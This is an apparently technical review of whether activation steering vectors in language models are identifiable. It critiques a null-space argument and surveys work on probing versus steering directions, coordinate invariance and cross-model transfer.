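Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector isn't unique even within one network. Adding a small vector $v$ to the hidden activations changes the logits by about $Jv$, where the entries of the Jacobian $J$ are the rates at which each logit changes with each hidden coordinate. If the null space of $J$ contains a nonzero vector $v_0$, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ gives the same first-order change, and infinitely many vectors have about the same effect as $v$.

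The experiments covered five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each steering vector was the mean difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. One formality pair consisted of a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and a request for a text to a friend about the same quarter.

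They then added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to $v$, and compared the steered outputs on 100 new prompts. Classifiers scored each output for the trait. They measured the difference between average scores in standard deviations (Cohen's d) and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean difference was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared $v$ with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, which puts them about 123 degrees apart, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They conclude that a vector's effect on behaviour can't show that the vector represents a concept.

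### Does the Jacobian have a null space?

Both models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, while their hidden vectors have 4,096 and 2,048 coordinates. The Jacobian therefore has far more rows than columns, so its shape does not force it to have a null space. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the Jacobian's rank can equal the number of hidden coordinates.

One near-exception is a push that only lengthens the final hidden vector. It has almost no effect on the logits, because both models rescale that vector to a fixed length before the readout. But the push that does this differs from prompt to prompt, and an interchangeable steering vector would have to work on every prompt.

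Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the Jacobian's effective rank is low, meaning that most directions have very little effect. But they measured the covariance of the activations over 200 prompts, not the Jacobian. They found 57 to 63 singular values above a cut-off in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and treated the remaining dimensions as the null space. With one vector per prompt, such a covariance matrix has a rank of at most 199. At least 95 per cent of Llama's dimensions would therefore have counted as null whatever the network computed. (The paper reports null fractions of about 94 and 86 per cent, but its own formula gives about 99 and 93.)

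Changing the activations along a direction in which they don't vary on the data can still change the output. Suppose every hidden vector in the data has the form $(t, 0)$ and the readout is $(1, b)$. The output is $t$ whatever $b$ is, but adding $(0, 1)$ to the hidden vector changes the output by $b$, which could be 0 or 100. Two networks can therefore have the same outputs and even the same activations on the data, yet respond differently to the same steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the low-variance directions coincide with the Jacobian's null space.

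A better test would measure the effect of each push on the output probabilities. Picozzi approximates the KL divergence that a small push $\delta$ causes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\, \delta$$

where $G$ combines the Jacobian with the Fisher metric of the output probabilities. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of the measured to the predicted divergence was 1.000. A null-space vector would give zero. This measure also doesn't depend on the choice of hidden coordinates, because $G$ changes with them and cancels the effect of $A$.

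### How large were the random pushes?

The random vectors in the main test had length 1, but the paper doesn't report the length of $v$. For scale, Sadeghi and Becker found that hidden vectors in a nearby layer of Llama-3.1-8B have a length of about 10. If $v$ has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a vector whose cosine with $v$ is 0.98, so the test would have compared two almost identical vectors. If $v$ has length 1, the cosine is 0.71 and the test is more demanding.

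A random push is also unlikely to affect any particular trait. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.016 along any direction we choose in advance. Even if every direction affected the outputs, few random ones would noticeably change the formality of the text. If a formality score depended linearly on the hidden vector, a 4,095-dimensional space of pushes would leave the score unchanged, though those pushes could change the output in other ways.

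Venkatesh and Kurapath describe a more informative test in an appendix. They added a perpendicular vector of the same length to $v$ and measured the distance between the logits before and after. In Qwen, this addition moved the logits 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as $v$ itself had. In Llama, the range was 0.54 to 0.84. Null-space vectors would have barely moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits further than adding a perpendicular one. But replacement both removes the effect of $v$ and adds a new effect. If the two effects are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the total distance. For formality in Llama, effects of 119 and 64 would give a distance of 135, close to the measured 137. We would therefore expect this result even if the perpendicular vectors had no special status.

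### Could both vectors have done little?

Steering with two vectors can give similar scores because both work or because neither does. The two sentiment vectors in Llama have a cosine of −0.54, so part of the second points opposite to the first. If the vectors have equal length and the network responds linearly, the second can match the first's effect only if its perpendicular part affects sentiment about 1.8 times as strongly, per unit of length, as the first vector does. That is possible, but it seems more likely to me that neither vector changed the classifier's scores much.

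We could check this by comparing each vector's steered outputs with unsteered ones, and by reversing the principal component, whose sign is arbitrary. If the component promotes positive sentiment, its negative should reduce positive sentiment. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their steering vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot the scores for $v$ as its strength increases from 0. But for the pair of vectors, they report only how the two sets of steered outputs differ.

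Some of their other results are less favourable to equivalence. When they tested 50 random directions per trait, the mean difference (Cohen's d) was 0.24 to 0.29 for politeness in Llama and for sentiment in both models, above their threshold of 0.2. On prompts like those used to find the vectors, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. However, Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so higher variance makes d smaller for a given difference.

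These experiments are compatible with many vectors having roughly the same effect on one trait, but they don't establish the stronger claim that there is a large null space.

### Different directions for reading and steering

Sadeghi and Becker provide better evidence for the weaker claim, because they compared directions at equal side effects. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using the family of directions

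$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to probing, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction approaches the mean difference. The strength of each push was adjusted until it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same small average KL divergence.

The best directions for probing had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but they were not the best for steering. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the mean-difference direction.

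For sentiment in Gemma, however, the best probe steered about as strongly as the mean difference and had the same average side effect, even though the two directions were quite different, with a cosine below 0.5. This result depended partly on the texts. When the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, the figure for that setting of $\lambda$ fell to 54 per cent. Gemma's mean difference also has a large component that is useful for neither probing nor steering. That component is closer to what Venkatesh and Kurapath were looking for than a random vector is.

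The intermediate directions in this family depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates $A$ turns $\Sigma$ into $A \Sigma A^{\top}$ but leaves the added term $\lambda I$ unchanged. If an intermediate direction steers best in one network, its counterpart in an equivalent network may not belong to that network's family.

### What could narrow the choice?

The architecture can favour some coordinates, as ReLU does with individual neurons. Random starting weights and the data are less promising sources of a favoured basis, because the weights usually have no preferred axes and the first linear layer mixes the data's axes. Some structure survives this mixing, such as the positions of words in a transformer and of image regions in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across an image.

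Suppose two equivalent models share an architecture such as Llama's, and a linear map $A$ relates their residual streams. The residual stream has no favoured basis, but the architecture still restricts $A$. Each block first rescales the residual vector to a fixed length, and the model does the same before the readout. If the activations are varied enough, $A$ must therefore preserve lengths up to a common factor, and so it also preserves cosines. This makes cosines more reliable here than the general rule suggests, although a rotation can still send any one direction to any other.

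Assuming that features are sparse can identify their directions without fixing the coordinates. Suppose a layer represents two features that rarely occur together, so that most hidden vectors lie on one of two lines through the origin, with directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Only a basis along these lines gives each such vector a single nonzero coordinate. If $A$ maps the first network's hidden vectors to the second's, it also maps the lines, so the sparsest basis consists of multiples of $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the first network and of $Av_1$ and $Av_2$ in the second. Sparse autoencoders use sparsity in this way to learn large dictionaries of features, but they usually measure error by Euclidean distance, so in practice the directions they find still depend somewhat on the coordinates.

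We can also use the weights to identify a direction, describing it by which neurons write to it and which read from it. A neuron's incoming weights act as a probe on the layer before it, and its outgoing weights act as a steering vector on the layer after it. The dot product of one neuron's outgoing weights with a later neuron's incoming weights, which measures their direct connection through the residual stream, is therefore the same in any linear coordinates.

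### Requiring agreement under interventions

We can also require two networks to respond alike when we change their activations. We then need to define the change in terms of inputs, because an instruction like "set neuron 2 to zero" depends on one network's coordinates. For example, we can add the difference between the hidden vectors for two chosen inputs, which makes sense in any network.

Suppose one network represents a number $x$ as $x$ and another as $x^3$, and both output $x$. We run each network on the input 1 and add to its hidden activation the difference between its activations for 3 and 2. The first network then outputs $1 + 3 - 2 = 2$. The second network's activation becomes $1 + 27 - 8 = 20$, so it outputs the cube root of 20, about 2.71. The intervention produces different outputs even though the networks agree on every input when their activations are left unchanged.

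Agreement under every intervention of this kind would imply an affine relation between the hidden layers, under some conditions. Let $\varphi$ be a continuous map that turns the first network's hidden vectors into the second's. Assume that the hidden vectors fill the whole space and that the later layers never give two of them the same output. If the networks agree whenever we add the difference between $b$ and $c$ to $a$, then

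$$\varphi(a + b - c) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b) - \varphi(c)$$

for all hidden vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, and only affine maps satisfy this. Interventions can therefore rule out the nonlinear maps, but not the linear ones that change cosines.

### Structure that doesn't depend on coordinates

A more radical approach keeps only the structure that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter, whether linear or not. If we can change the coordinates of every layer, including the input and output, the only structure that survives near a given input is the rank of the Jacobian between each pair of layers. This is because multiplying a Jacobian on both sides by suitable invertible matrices turns it into a matrix with some number of ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that number is the rank. For example, a low rank could show that a layer of 1,000 neurons passes on only ten numbers'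 worth of information. The effective rank, which counts only the singular values above a cut-off, may not survive, because stretching a direction can move a singular value across the cut-off.

Relabelling the inputs and outputs also preserves some global structure. A function that sends five of six inputs to one output and the sixth to another cannot be relabelled into one that sends three inputs to each output. For continuous inputs, this structure is topological, such as whether the inputs that produce a given output form a line or a circle.

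By this standard, there are no activation directions, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can bend a straight line into a curve. Sparsity also becomes meaningless, since we can always choose coordinates that make a layer's computation look sparse. The standard therefore seems too permissive for much of interpretability.

One objection is that not every change of coordinates leaves a neural network of the same form. If we allow only changes that the weights can absorb, the uniqueness theorems apply, and for ReLU layers they leave only reorderings and rescalings. But the theorems exclude special weight settings, and training may push networks towards those settings. Many networks are easy to prune, which suggests that it does. We could instead take preferred coordinates from the data, such as the arrangement of pixels in an image, but this would bring in our own knowledge of the data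 when we want to know what the network has learned. Another option is to accept only coordinates that stay nearly the same when the weights change slightly.

### Degenerate parameters and features of the data

Weights are degenerate if changing them doesn't affect the network's behaviour on the data. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argued in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that such weights can obscure a network's structure. They identified three sources of degeneracy: linear dependence between a layer's activations, linear dependence between the gradients passed back to it, and ReLU neurons that are on for the same inputs. They proposed an "interaction basis" that is unaffected by the two kinds of linear dependence.

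Degeneracy can weaken a favoured basis, for example when two ReLU neurons are always both on or both off. Suppose we replace the first neuron's input with the sum of both inputs. The inputs $(3, 4)$ become $(7, 4)$, so both neurons stay on, and $(-3, -4)$ become $(-7, -4)$, so both stay off. The next layer can undo the mixing exactly, so on this data there is no reason to prefer the individual neurons to mixtures of them.

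Even a stable direction may reflect the data more than the computation. If photographs of cats and trucks form two separate clusters of pixel values, a layer with random weights will usually keep the clusters apart. A probe, a principal component or a sparse dictionary could then find a "cat direction", although the network has learned nothing about cats. Training may lead later layers to use this direction, but we can't tell from the activations alone. For example, Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that best detected truthfulness were poor at changing the model's answers. A steering experiment can show that later layers respond to a direction, but not that they normally use it.

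### Moving steering vectors between architectures

Separately trained models aren't equivalent, so no theorem provides a matrix $A$ between their hidden layers. Researchers instead estimate one from both models' activations on the same inputs. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to transfer probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between language models of different sizes.

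Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between their three model families using maps fitted to 12,800 neutral texts. They transferred steering vectors with the source-to-target map, and probes with the transpose of the target-to-source map, which plays the role of $A^{-\top}$. The transferred probes achieved 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. The transferred mean-difference vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target's own vectors.

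Probes kept more than steering vectors did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. The comparisons also weren't independent, since they all involved the same three models. The maps explained only 13 to 47 per cent of the variance on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, compared with 48 to 70 per cent on neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from a real difference between the models.

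A rotation is sometimes enough to map one model's activation directions onto another's. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between language models each trained on a single language, then used them to insert factual concepts from one model into another. This succeeded 66 to 85 per cent of the time across five target languages, compared with 76 to 98 per cent when the concept came from the same model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that vectors derived from the Jacobians of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. In those coordinates, the angle between two words' vectors predicts how steering towards one word affects the other.

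Cosines between different models' raw vectors can be misleading. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared emotion vectors in models that process both images and text. For pairs that included Ministral-3, the cosines were almost zero. A map fitted on neutral faces raised them to 0.64–0.72, and adding or subtracting the mapped vectors changed the expressed emotion as intended. Maps fitted on 3,000 general photographs also worked. Applying the image-based maps to vectors derived from text gave cosines of only 0.18–0.29, but the mapped vectors still steered selectively. This is further evidence that quite different directions can have similar effects on a single concept.

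Corresponding vectors in two models can also promote different words. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared concept vectors in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. The similarities between concepts were more consistent across models than the 20 words each vector promoted most. The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.028, or about one shared word.

Activation directions can fail to transfer even between closely related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a sibling model trained to reason.

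The measured success of steering transfer also depends on the steering strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, discusses Agarwal's 2026 study of transfer between architectures. Agarwal's method had a win rate of 71 per cent at the best positive strength for each pair of models, but a mean effect of −0.004 at a fixed strength. Pinto notes that picking the best of several noisy results biases the estimate upwards, but doesn't claim to know how much of the gap this explains.

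Pinto tested the same steering vectors in ordinary chat and in agents that use tools. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, steering was about ten times as effective in the agent as in chat at one strength, but only 0.84 times as effective at another. The model and the direction were the same in both settings, so a weak effect at one strength doesn't show that a transferred vector points the wrong way.
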